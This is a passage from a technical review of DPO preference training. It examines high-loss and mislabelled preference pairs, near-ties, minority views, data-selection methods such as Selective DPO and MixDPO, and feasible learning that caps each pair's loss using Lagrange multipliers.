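The appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper contains three Argilla pairs from each of three points in the ranking. In the easiest pairs, the preferred response is short and clear, while the rejected one is written in the voice of an excited, giggling child. Around the 60th percentile, near the point where training stops helping, the labels are right but the tasks require skill, such as adding 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012 or translating from Japanese into Filipino.

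In one of the pairs with the highest losses, the prompt asks for punctuation in the title of a travel article. The rejected response is the punctuated title, and the preferred one adds a long description of the coast. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is "Yes." and the preferred one is in the childish voice that is rejected in the easiest pairs. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest examples as likely mislabelled, out of line with the rest of the data, or conceptually complex.

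Nine pairs are too few to show how common each type is, but they suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. Limited ability may explain many of the moderately high losses, and contradiction more of the highest ones. A model that learns from many pairs to avoid the childish voice will get a large negative margin on a pair that prefers it, because of the interference between pairs described earlier. *RE-PO* (2025), which presents a method for discounting suspect labels, contains a similar example from a version of UltraFeedback. The prompt allows only a number from 1 to 14 as the answer. The preferred response begins with the correct number but continues with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method estimated a 0.037 probability that the label was right.

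Response length was a weak predictor, although it could in principle multiply small changes into large losses. Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and lower reward-model margins, but the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped too much for either feature to identify the difficult ones reliably.

### Training without the hard pairs

Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method, keeps the pairs with the lowest held-out losses and trains on them from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, they kept half the pairs. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's responses to 805 prompts with those from GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral-7B's win rate was 28.9% with Selective DPO and 12.5% with ordinary DPO, while Llama-3-8B's was 25.3% and 15.5%. The ordering contributed little, since models trained on the easy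 pairs in random order did about as well in a separate comparison.

These gains in average quality are large, but they do not directly measure change in the worst responses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses, which explains part of the gains. With the benchmark's correction for length, the gains shrink from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral-7B and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama-3-8B. The DPO results come from an earlier paper, so the comparison may also include other differences in training.

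Dropping the hard pairs also lowered scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the many mathematics questions among the discarded pairs and to the model often writing correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring did not accept. The other three models they tested also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

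Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 19.5%, compared with 16.8% for the full dataset and 17.5% for a random tenth. The low-margin pairs also outperformed the full data on three other datasets, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. After correction for length, however, the low-margin pairs and the full dataset had the same win rate on UltraFeedback (18.4%).

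They argue theoretically that the model learns most from the pairs with the smallest margins because those pairs have the largest gradients. But they exclude negative margins from this argument as undesirable, although their selection rule picks those pairs first. The results may differ because the margins were computed with different kinds of model. Deng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used models trained on part of the same dataset, so a negative margin meant that a pair went against the dataset's pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already been through preference training elsewhere, so a low margin meant that the pair departed from what that model had learned and could provide new information. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the gains are small enough that differences in training settings could also account for them.

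### Near-ties

Near-ties, pairs whose two responses are about equally good, can appear in the tail, even though their margin should be close to zero and their loss close to 0.693. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows this for translation. Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. After DPO training on clear pairs alone, at $\beta = 0.1$, held-out near-ties had an average margin of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. The model gave most of them a preference probability close to 0 or 1.

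A near-tie's label is almost arbitrary, so many of these extreme margins favour the translation labelled worse. If the margins followed a normal distribution, 38% of the near-ties would have a loss above 3.5, as would 17% of the clear pairs, whose margins averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 12.0. These margins directly measure the overconfidence described in the previous section. Adding near-ties to the training data cut the standard deviation of the margins on held-out near-ties to 4.8 but made the translations worse. Two variants of DPO that assign an explicit probability to a tie cut it to 1.3 and 2.0 without the same loss of quality.

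Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue for keeping near-ties and training on them differently. They define the margin as the gap between the two responses' quality scores, which come with the dataset, so measuring it requires no DPO model. In UltraFeedback and the Argilla set, about half of the pairs have a margin of roughly one point or less. In one of the pairs with the smallest margins, both responses scored 8 and differ only in whether one should infuse ideas "into" or "to" a brainstorming session.

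Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest. It applies DPO to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the remaining 7,387, training the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignoring the rejected one. This is meant to let the model learn from the better response without forcing it to separate two nearly identical texts. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 16.8% to 36.7% and its length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%. For Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 4.7% to 6.7% and the length-corrected rate from 5.1% to 7.7%.

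The result depends heavily on the threshold for the switch. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-corrected rate for Llama-3-8B to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO. A threshold of 1.5, which sends half the data to supervised fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 3.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6% with the same model, compared with 20.4% for DPO.

Pang and colleagues also evaluated Selective DPO and got results much less favourable than the original ones. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with length-corrected rates in brackets. The judges differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

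| Model and data | Source | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Gao and colleagues | 12.5% (15.1%) | 28.9% (27.1%) |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Pang and colleagues | 4.7% (5.1%) | 5.5% (3.9%) |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Gao and colleagues | 15.5% (18.2%) | 25.3% (24.9%) |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Pang and colleagues | 16.8% (9.4%) | 30.4% (8.9%) |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | Pang and colleagues | 12.2% (2.9%) | 5.2% (3.6%) |
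| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO data | Pang and colleagues | 20.3% (19.5%) | 1.1% (3.3%) |

In the repeat on UltraFeedback, Selective DPO loses its advantage for both models once the benchmark corrects for length. The collapse in the last row looks more like a failed training run than a property of the method, and a competing team may not tune the method as well as its inventors would. Even so, the benefit of dropping the hardest half of the pairs is less certain than it seemed from the original results.

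A narrow gap in quality scores also doesn't necessarily mean a high DPO loss. Pang and colleagues report a positive correlation between the score gap and held-out DPO loss. Taken literally, this means that clearer pairs have higher losses, but treating both a narrow gap and a high loss as signs of difficulty, as they do, requires the opposite. MixDPO is therefore evidence about how to train on near-ties, and only indirectly about the pairs with the largest losses.

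### Minority views

Annotators often disagree, usually for understandable reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. In the samples they studied by hand, differences in length or detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss still predicted a decisive winner on divided pairs, much as they did on pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

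A minority's labels get high losses even if nobody has made a mistake and the model is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of judges who agree nine times out of ten, the best possible margin still left a loss of 2.30 on the dissenting label. In general, if a share $p$ of people hold the minority preference, a calibrated model's loss on their labels is $-\log p$, which is 1.61 for a minority of 20%, 3.00 for 5% and 4.61 for 1%. The labels of smaller minorities therefore fall further into the tail.

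Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, found worse results than this calculation predicts for a well-fitted model. They built synthetic dialogues from international survey questions, in which the preferred responses expressed each opinion as often as people in a given country held it. When they trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, with DPO, margins rose on test pairs that preferred the most common opinion. On pairs that preferred the least common one, margins were negative and kept falling as training continued, so the loss was above 0.693 and growing. The gap between the model's distribution of opinions and the real one also widened. Their alternative method narrowed the gap by first training the model to match the distribution of opinions, then applying the DPO loss to responses conditioned on a stated opinion.

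The experiment shows that a filter based on held-out loss can remove minority views. It used small models and data designed to contain opposing opinions, so it does not show what share of the tail in a general dataset consists of such views. Selective DPO would tend to discard pairs that express minority views first, and a method that gives less weight to suspect labels could treat them as errors. If a dataset keeps only the majority's label for each pair, the minority's labels never enter the loss, so a model can have a low maximum loss on a held-out set and still serve the people who disagreed with the majority poorly.

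## Training with an upper limit on every pair's loss

Training on the average loss lets very low losses on many pairs offset a very high loss on one. Feasible learning, the method of Ramirez and colleagues, prevents this by setting the same upper limit, $\epsilon$, on the loss of every training example. Training has no other goal, so a model is acceptable if and only if no example's loss exceeds the limit.

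### What the limit requires

Written as an optimisation problem, feasible learning has a constant objective and one constraint for each of the $n$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; 0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

In DPO, an upper limit $\epsilon$ on a pair's loss $\ell$ sets a lower limit on its margin $m$. Because $\sigma(m) = e^{-\ell}$, the pair meets the limit when $\sigma(m) \ge e^{-\epsilon}$, or equivalently when $m \ge -\ln(e^{\epsilon} - 1)$.

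| Limit $\epsilon$ | Lowest allowed probability of the label | Lowest allowed margin | Shift in log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 0.693 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.54 | −5.4 |

A limit of $\log 2$, or 0.693, requires only that the margin not be negative. The reference model already meets it, since every margin is zero before training. Feasible learning would therefore leave the model unchanged at this limit or any higher one. No model can meet a limit of zero, because the DPO loss is positive at every finite margin. Useful limits lie between zero and $\log 2$, but Ramirez and colleagues do not report which value they used for DPO.

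A limit above zero can also reduce the overconfidence described earlier, because feasible learning does not reward lowering a loss that is already below $\epsilon$. In the earlier example of judges who agree nine times out of ten, the best margin was 2.2, which is the margin needed to meet a limit of 0.105. The same limit would be too strict for a pair on which judges agree only six times out of ten. The method allows a different limit for each pair, but setting these limits would require knowing how much people agree on each pair.

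Because the objective in feasible learning is constant, it does not rank the models that meet the limits, and the optimisation algorithm determines which one training produces. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) describes this as a weakness and combines the limits with an average objective. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the algorithm's effect with polynomials fitted to 20 noisy points from a cosine wave. High-degree polynomials fitted by least squares followed the noise, while those that only had to stay within a limit at each point were smoother. The least-squares curves also met the limits, so the smoother result came from the solver as well as from the problem it was solving.

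### How the multipliers enforce the limits

A constant objective has no gradient to follow. Ramirez and colleagues obtain one with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Each pair has a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, which is the weight on its constraint, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \big(\ell_i(\theta) - \epsilon\big).$$

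If any pair's loss is above $\epsilon$, raising its multiplier increases the sum without bound, so the inner maximum is infinite. If every pair's loss is at most $\epsilon$, the maximum is zero. The models that minimise this maximum are therefore the ones that meet all the limits, if any exist.

Jumping straight from zero to infinity would be useless for training, so the algorithm moves the multipliers gradually. They all start at zero. For each batch of pairs, training then takes three steps:

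1. Compute the loss on each pair in the batch.
2. Move each of those pairs' multipliers by a step size times the difference between the loss and the limit, without letting it fall below zero: $\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda(\ell_i - \epsilon)\}$.
3. Move the model's parameters down the gradient of the losses, with each pair weighted by its multiplier: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta \ell_i$.

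Training has to update the multipliers first, because otherwise every pair would have zero weight in the model's first step. Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa described this kind of alternating update in 1958. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) used the same rule for multipliers, including the floor at zero, but set its limits on average losses. One multiplier then covered a whole dataset, and a few examples could still have losses above the limit while the average stayed within it.

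Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\eta_\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier step size that Ramirez and colleagues used for DPO. For a pair with a loss of 0.2, each visit would lower the multiplier by 0.03, but it can't go below zero, so it stays at zero. For a pair with a loss of 3.5, each visit raises the multiplier by 0.3, so it reaches 3.0 after ten visits if the loss doesn't change.

DPO already gives each pair a weight of $1 - e^{-\ell}$, and the multiplier scales that weight. The table applies this to the first model in the ten-pair example, after ten visits with unchanged losses.

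| Pairs | Loss of each | Multiplier | Multiplier × DPO weight | Share of total weight | Share under average-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight easy pairs | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 48% |
| Ninth pair | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 8% | 20% |
| Worst pair | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.91 | 92% | 32% |

In feasible learning, the worst pair's DPO weight still cannot exceed 1, but its multiplier can grow without limit. The method also reverses the interference calculated earlier. The easy pairs have multipliers of zero, so training no longer lowers the worst pair's margin on their account. Instead, training on the worst pair lowers their margins, and their losses can rise from 0.2 to the limit of 0.5 before their multipliers start to grow.

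A multiplier depends on a pair's past losses as well as its current one, so it responds late. If the loss on the worst pair falls to 0.3 after those ten visits, its multiplier shrinks by only 0.02 per visit and takes 150 visits to return to zero. During that time, training keeps lowering a loss that is already within the limit. The DPO runs made 20 passes over the data, so a multiplier of this size would not have reached zero. Ramirez and colleagues mention a remedy from control engineering, the proportional–integral controller. It adds a term that depends on the current excess, so the weight on a pair drops as soon as its loss falls.

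Hounie and colleagues build a similar immediate response into the training objective with the augmented Lagrangian method. The weight on a pair's loss gradient becomes $\max\{0,\; \lambda_i + 2\rho(\ell_i - \epsilon)\}$, where $\rho$ is a positive constant. This made training less sensitive to the multiplier step size in an experiment on ranking search passages. With the ordinary method, ranking quality, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.49 as the step size decreased from 1 to 0.001. With the augmented method, it stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 for step sizes from 0.1 to 0.001.

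### Limits that no model can meet

If a dataset contains the same two responses twice with opposite labels, the margin is $m$ on one copy and $-m$ on the other, so the two losses add up to at least $2\log 2$, or 1.386. With a limit of 0.5 on each pair, their total loss exceeds the combined limit of 1 by at least 0.386, whatever the model does. If the model changes little between visits to the two copies, a step size of 0.1 therefore makes the sum of their multipliers grow by at least 0.0386 on every pass over the data, for as long as training continues. The cycle of preferences described earlier has the same effect, because at least one of its three pairs must have a loss of 0.693 or more.

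As the multipliers grow, the model takes larger steps. The contradictory copies usually fall in different batches, so the model moves one way for the first copy and back for the second, by larger amounts each time. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the poor results of feasible learning in an age-estimation task to runaway multipliers. Some photographs in that task appeared twice with different ages.

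Short runs are less exposed to this problem. After 20 visits, a pair whose loss stays at 3.5 has a multiplier of 6.0, which is large but may not be enough to destabilise training. The age-estimation runs were much longer, at 150 passes.

A limit that the model can meet can also do harm. A large language model can often memorise an isolated pair with a wrong label, and feasible learning requires it to do so. The multiplier on that pair keeps growing until the pair's loss falls to the limit, even if the label contradicts the rest of the dataset.

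### Allowing exceptions at a cost

Resilient feasible learning lets each pair exceed the limit by an amount $u_i$, called its slack, and makes the total cost of the slack the quantity to minimise:

$$\min_{\theta,\, u \ge 0} \; \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \epsilon + u_i.$$

(The coefficient $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR.) Any model now satisfies the constraints if the slacks are large enough, so the problem always has feasible solutions. If some model meets the original limits, the best slacks are all zero and the problem is the same as before.

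The slacks do not need to be trained. With multipliers, the quantity for each pair is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}u_i^2 + \lambda_i(\ell_i - \epsilon - u_i).$$

Its derivative with respect to $u_i$ is $\alpha u_i - \lambda_i$, which is zero at $u_i = \lambda_i/\alpha$. Substituting this value leaves

$$\lambda_i(\ell_i - \epsilon) - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{2\alpha},$$

the original term minus a penalty on large multipliers. The derivative with respect to $\lambda_i$ then gives the new update:

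$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \left(1 - \frac{\eta_\lambda}{\alpha}\right)\lambda_i + \eta_\lambda(\ell_i - \epsilon)\right\}.$$

At each visit, the update now shrinks the multiplier by a fixed fraction, $\eta_\lambda/\alpha$, and then adds the new excess. If the loss stays the same, the multiplier settles at $\alpha(\ell_i - \epsilon)$, where the decay and the excess balance. The table compares the two versions for $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\eta_\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

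| Pair | Visits | Multiplier, feasible learning | Multiplier, resilient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stuck at 3.5 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.95 |
| | 20 | 6.0 | 2.64 |
| | 100 | 30.0 | 3.00 |
| Contradictory copy, loss stuck at 0.693 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| | 20 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| | 100 | 1.93 | 0.19 |

The decay also returns the multiplier to zero sooner after a pair improves. If the loss on the worst pair falls from 3.5 to 0.3 after ten visits, the multiplier reaches zero after 23 more visits instead of 150. The step size should be smaller than $\alpha$, since otherwise the decay removes the whole multiplier or more in a single update.

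The penalty on the multipliers also makes it possible to solve the inner maximisation exactly. The best multiplier is $\alpha\max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$, and putting it back into the formula leaves an ordinary training loss with no multipliers:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; \ell_i - \epsilon)^2.$$

Resilient feasible learning is therefore equivalent to minimising the squared excess loss above $\epsilon$, which Ramirez and colleagues call the clamped-and-squared form. Here $\alpha$ only rescales the total, so it does not change which model is best, but it does affect how the multiplier algorithm reaches that model. For a badly misordered DPO pair, the loss is close to $-m$, so the squared excess grows quadratically as the margin $m$ falls. Resilient feasible learning thus belongs to the same family as the squared hinge loss described earlier, with a cut-off at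 a margin of 0.43 when $\epsilon = 0.5$.

Because the penalty is quadratic, one pair that exceeds the limit by 3 adds as much penalty as nine pairs that each exceed it by 1, so the best model spreads the excess over many pairs if it can. This suits a dataset whose difficult pairs are labelled correctly. It is less suitable when one pair is mislabelled, because it would then be better to leave that pair's loss high than to raise the loss on the others.

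Large exceptions add less to the objective when the penalty on slack is linear. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Everywhere Learning* that a penalty of $\gamma u_i$ is equivalent to capping every multiplier at $\gamma$, and that the algorithm only needs to cut off larger values. They note that a linear penalty tends to relax a few limits and leave the rest intact. Their problem also has an average objective. With the constant objective of feasible learning, the problem reduces to minimising the total excess, $\gamma\sum_i \max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$. A pair with a loss of 3.5 could then have a weight of at most $0.97\gamma$, and a pair with a loss of 0.9 at most $0.59\gamma$. These are the weights of ordinary DPO times $\gamma$, except that pairs within the limit have no weight. A cap therefore limits the influence of a wrong label, but it also restores the ceiling on weight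 that kept average-loss training from correcting the worst pairs.

### Why keep the multipliers

The resilient problem has the same solutions as an ordinary loss that squares each pair's excess over the limit, but Ramirez and colleagues keep the multipliers because the two forms behave differently during training. The squared form produces very large gradients when a loss is high and almost none when it is just above the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and a pair's loss falls from 3.5 to 0.51 after ten visits. With $\alpha = 1$, the squared form cuts the pair's weight from 3.0 to 0.01, which is too small to do much to bring the loss below the limit. The multiplier falls only from 1.95 to 1.76 at the next visit, so training keeps lowering the pair's loss.

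The multiplier form also has a theoretical advantage over feasible learning without slack. For a fixed model, the penalised problem has exactly one best set of multipliers, and Ramirez and colleagues cite results showing that alternating updates converge for problems with this structure. These results do not guarantee that training finds the model with the smallest possible excess, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

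The practical case for multipliers comes from image tasks, where the squared form diverged at high learning rates. Even at a tenth of the usual rate, it produced less accurate classifiers, although their largest losses were lower than those of the multiplier form. Ramirez and colleagues report no such comparison for DPO. The numerical problem may be milder there, because every DPO loss starts at 0.693, whereas an image classifier that assigns high probability to the wrong class can have a much larger loss.

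The number of passes over the data also matters. At a pair's first visit, its multiplier goes from zero to $\eta_\lambda\max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$, which gives the same gradient as the squared form with $\alpha = \eta_\lambda$. The multipliers carry no history until the second visit, so the two forms would be identical in a one-pass run and would differ little over the two passes that Deng and colleagues used. The 20 passes in the DPO experiment gave the multipliers time to accumulate. Someone who normally trains for one or two passes would need more compute for the extra passes.

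The limits add negligible computation and memory to each pass over the data. Training already computes the loss on each pair, and the gradient of the weighted sum takes one backward pass, as the gradient of the average does. The only extra storage is one number per pair. For the 12,859 pairs in the DPO experiment, that is about 50 kilobytes at standard precision, compared with gigabytes for a model of 8 billion parameters. Hounie and colleagues point out that the numbers can stay off the graphics processor until a batch needs them. In their passage-ranking task, an epoch took an average of 910 seconds with per-example limits and 888 with slack, against 931 to 942 for the methods without per-example multipliers. These small differences are not meaningful, because the epoch times for the two multiplier methods had standard deviations of more than 100 seconds.

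Tuning may be a greater burden than computation. Feasible learning adds two settings, $\epsilon$ and the multiplier step size, and the resilient version adds $\alpha$. A step size that is too small slows convergence, and one that is too large harms performance. In the image tasks, step sizes across several orders of magnitude worked, but finding a good $\alpha$ sometimes took extensive searching. Ramirez and colleagues did not repeat these tests for DPO because of the expense.

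### Two similar goals

Minimising the maximum loss also protects the worst pair, but it sets no threshold below which a loss is acceptable. With a limit of 0.5, feasible learning accepts a model whose worst loss is 0.45 even if another model's is 0.40, whereas minimising the maximum requires the second model. Ramirez and colleagues observe that the lowest achievable maximum is the tightest limit $\epsilon$ for which feasible learning has a solution. A looser limit allows a higher maximum loss on the training set but reduces the pressure to fit the hardest pair, which may be mislabelled.

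The support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, is a closer relative because it also sets a requirement for each training example. The hard-margin version must put every example on the correct side of a boundary, and it chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap. Feasible learning requires only a set level of confidence on each example and has no counterpart to the widest gap. If no boundary separates the classes, the hard-margin version has no solution, while the feasible learning algorithm still produces a model, though not one that meets every limit. The soft-margin version allows violations but penalizes them, as resilient feasible learning does. However, its penalty on slack is linear, and it still has a separate objective, which is to keep the classifier's parameters small. Hounie and colleagues describe it as a special case of their method, which also combines slack with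 an objective.

### What multipliers show about hard pairs

If a multiplier in feasible learning never touches the floor, its value is the step size times the sum of all the pair's past excesses, so it reflects the pair's losses throughout training, unlike the final loss. With a loss limit of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, a multiplier of 3.0 means an accumulated excess of 30, which could come from ten visits at a loss of 3.5 or 150 visits at a loss of 0.7.

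Ramirez and colleagues found this history informative in the age-estimation task. Some of the photographs with the largest multipliers had small errors by the end of training. These included a photograph of an unusually old person, a blurred photograph, and one of a person who appeared more than once with different labels. The model took a long time to fit these examples, and a list sorted by final loss would have missed them. In a simpler task with points in a plane, the points with the largest multipliers were near the boundary between two classes. Many examples had multipliers of zero late in training, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest that dropping them could save computation.

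The decay in the resilient version erases part of this record. With $\eta_\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, an excess loses about 65% of its influence on the multiplier after ten visits. Once the multiplier has settled at $\alpha(\ell_i - \epsilon)$, it adds no information beyond the current loss. A larger $\alpha$ preserves more history but allows larger multipliers on pairs that can never meet the limit.

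In problems that combine limits with another objective, a multiplier also measures how much the objective could improve if the limit were slightly looser. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation fails for feasible learning, because its objective is constant. Where it does apply, Boero and colleagues note that when a model has to meet the same limit on common and rare examples, a multiplier measures an example's effect on the objective relative to how common such examples are. Rare examples can therefore have large multipliers without being especially difficult. In their experiment, a classifier predicted whether teams of AI agents would solve programming tasks from two sources, and examples from the smaller source had larger multipliers.

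A large multiplier is therefore no better than a large loss as evidence of why a preference pair is hard to fit. Rarity can also make a pair hard to fit. Checking both the multiplier and the loss helps somewhat. If the multiplier is large but the final loss is low, the model learned the pair late or memorised it. If both are high, the pair still conflicts with the rest of the data or exceeds the model's ability.

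Ordinary multipliers exist only for the training pairs. *Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) trains a function that computes a multiplier from the example itself, so it also applies to new examples. The function estimates how much a limit on a new example would affect the best achievable objective. A more flexible function can match the ideal multipliers more closely but needs more data to do so reliably. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro tested the method on tasks that included image classification and making language models forget selected material, but not on DPO.

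The limits, too, apply only to the training pairs. *Everywhere Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, a model that meets the limit on every training example will exceed it on only a small share of new ones, and that the share shrinks as the training set grows. One condition is that the model cannot fit arbitrary labels too easily, which is doubtful for a large language model. The guarantee also covers only how many new examples exceed the limit, not by how much. If the share is 1%, ten pairs in a held-out set of 1,000 could have losses far above $\epsilon$.

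## What the limit did to average and worst losses on held-out data

Ramirez and colleagues compared average-loss training with resilient feasible learning (RFL) on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and StableLM Zephyr 3B, a smaller chat model from Stability AI. RFL gave both models a lower maximum loss and a higher average loss on held-out pairs. The maximum fell substantially, but the experiment lacks the controls needed to tell how much of the drop came from the limit.

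The training data were the cleaned Intel Orca pairs, each with one response from an OpenAI model and one from Llama 2 13B. To save memory, Ramirez and colleagues compressed the frozen weights to four bits and trained only rank-8 adapters. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and made 20 passes over the data, which is a long run for DPO. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, used two passes for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B at the same $\beta$. The extra passes give a model trained on average loss more time to become overconfident.

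| Model | Pairs | Measure | Average-loss training | RFL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Training | Average | 0.387 | 0.401 | +4% |
| Llama | Training | Maximum | 3.769 | 2.843 | −25% |
| Llama | Test | Average | 0.395 | 0.424 | +7% |
| Llama | Test | Maximum | 3.395 | 2.693 | −21% |
| Zephyr | Training | Average | 0.269 | 0.321 | +19% |
| Zephyr | Training | Maximum | 3.354 | 1.368 | −59% |
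| Zephyr | Test | Average | 0.402 | 0.457 | +14% |
| Zephyr | Test | Maximum | 7.423 | 5.350 | −28% |

Every loss starts at 0.693, so the improvement from that value is a fairer scale for judging the effect on average performance. Average-loss training lowered Llama's test average by 0.298, and RFL lowered it by 0.269, about a tenth less. For Zephyr, the improvement was about a fifth smaller with RFL. Ramirez and colleagues call the effect on average performance marginal in their abstract, but that is hard to say of the Zephyr result.

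Most of Llama's reduction in the largest training loss carried over to the test pairs. Zephyr's largest loss fell by nearly the same amount on both sets (1.99 in training and 2.07 in testing), but the percentage reduction was half as large on the test pairs because its largest test loss after average-loss training was more than twice its largest training loss. Zephyr's average loss was also well above its training level on the test pairs, and both gaps are signs of overfitting. Llama's average was almost the same on both sets. Even with RFL, Zephyr's largest test loss was nearly four times its largest training loss, so limiting the loss on training pairs gave only loose control over the loss on new ones.

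Losses under RFL exceeded its limit on some training pairs too. Any useful limit is below 0.693, and both training maxima are far above that.

### The largest losses as changes in log-probability

At $\beta = 0.1$, the worst test losses correspond to these shifts in log-probability, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

| Model and method | Maximum test loss | Shift in log-probability | Probability of the label |
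|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average-loss training | 3.395 | −33.6 | 0.034 |
| Llama, RFL | 2.693 | −26.2 | 0.068 |
| Zephyr, average-loss training | 7.423 | −74.2 | 0.0006 |
| Zephyr, RFL | 5.350 | −53.5 | 0.005 |

For Llama's worst test pair, average-loss training multiplied the odds in favour of the rejected response by about $4 \times 10^{14}$, and RFL by about $2 \times 10^{11}$. These factors apply to whole responses. In *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a DPO run on a different model and dataset, preferred responses had an average log-probability of −336 and rejected ones −404. On that scale, shifts of 26 to 74 nats are 8% to 22% of the average preferred response's log-probability.

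RFL reduced the worst loss, but every maximum in the experiment is above 0.693, so the worst pair in each set still has a negative margin. The maxima do not show that any particular pair improved by 7 or 21 nats, because the worst pair after average-loss training may not be the worst pair after RFL.

### Where the distributions cross

The cumulative distributions of the test losses cross, much like those of the two models in the ten-pair example. The method with the limit produced fewer pairs with very small losses and fewer with very large ones, as expected from a method that stops lowering a pair's loss once that loss is within the limit.

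The crossing also explains how the average and the maximum can move in opposite directions. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, lowering the worst loss by 0.70 would reduce the average by only 0.0007. Llama's average rose by 0.029, so small increases on many pairs must have outweighed the reductions in the tail.

In the main text, Ramirez and colleagues write that CVaR was lower with feasible learning than with average-loss training "across all loss percentiles". That cannot be right for Llama, because CVaR over all the pairs is the average loss, which was lower with average-loss training. In the appendix, they claim lower CVaR only in the tail, which is consistent with the averages.

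The mistake may be hard to see on a plot. In the first section's example of two ten-pair models, if each of the second model's eight easy pairs had a loss of 0.49 instead of 0.45, its average would also be higher.

| Worst fraction of pairs | CVaR, first model | CVaR, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.644 | 0.648 |
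| 100% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second model has the lower CVaR until the fraction includes nearly all the pairs. If the Llama curves also cross at the far end, the claim about the tail would still hold.

A less important inconsistency is that the table of DPO losses lists RFL, while the plots refer to feasible learning without slack. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the reductions listed under RFL to plain feasible learning, so the two labels probably refer to the same runs. If they don't, the DPO experiment has no curves for the method in the table.

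### Random variation and weaker training

The DPO losses have no error bars. Ramirez and colleagues state that their results are averages over five random seeds unless they say otherwise, but only the image tables include standard deviations. There, the standard deviation of the largest test loss was 3% to 15% of its mean. If the largest DPO losses vary by similar amounts, the reductions of 21% and 28% could be much larger than the variation between seeds or only slightly larger.

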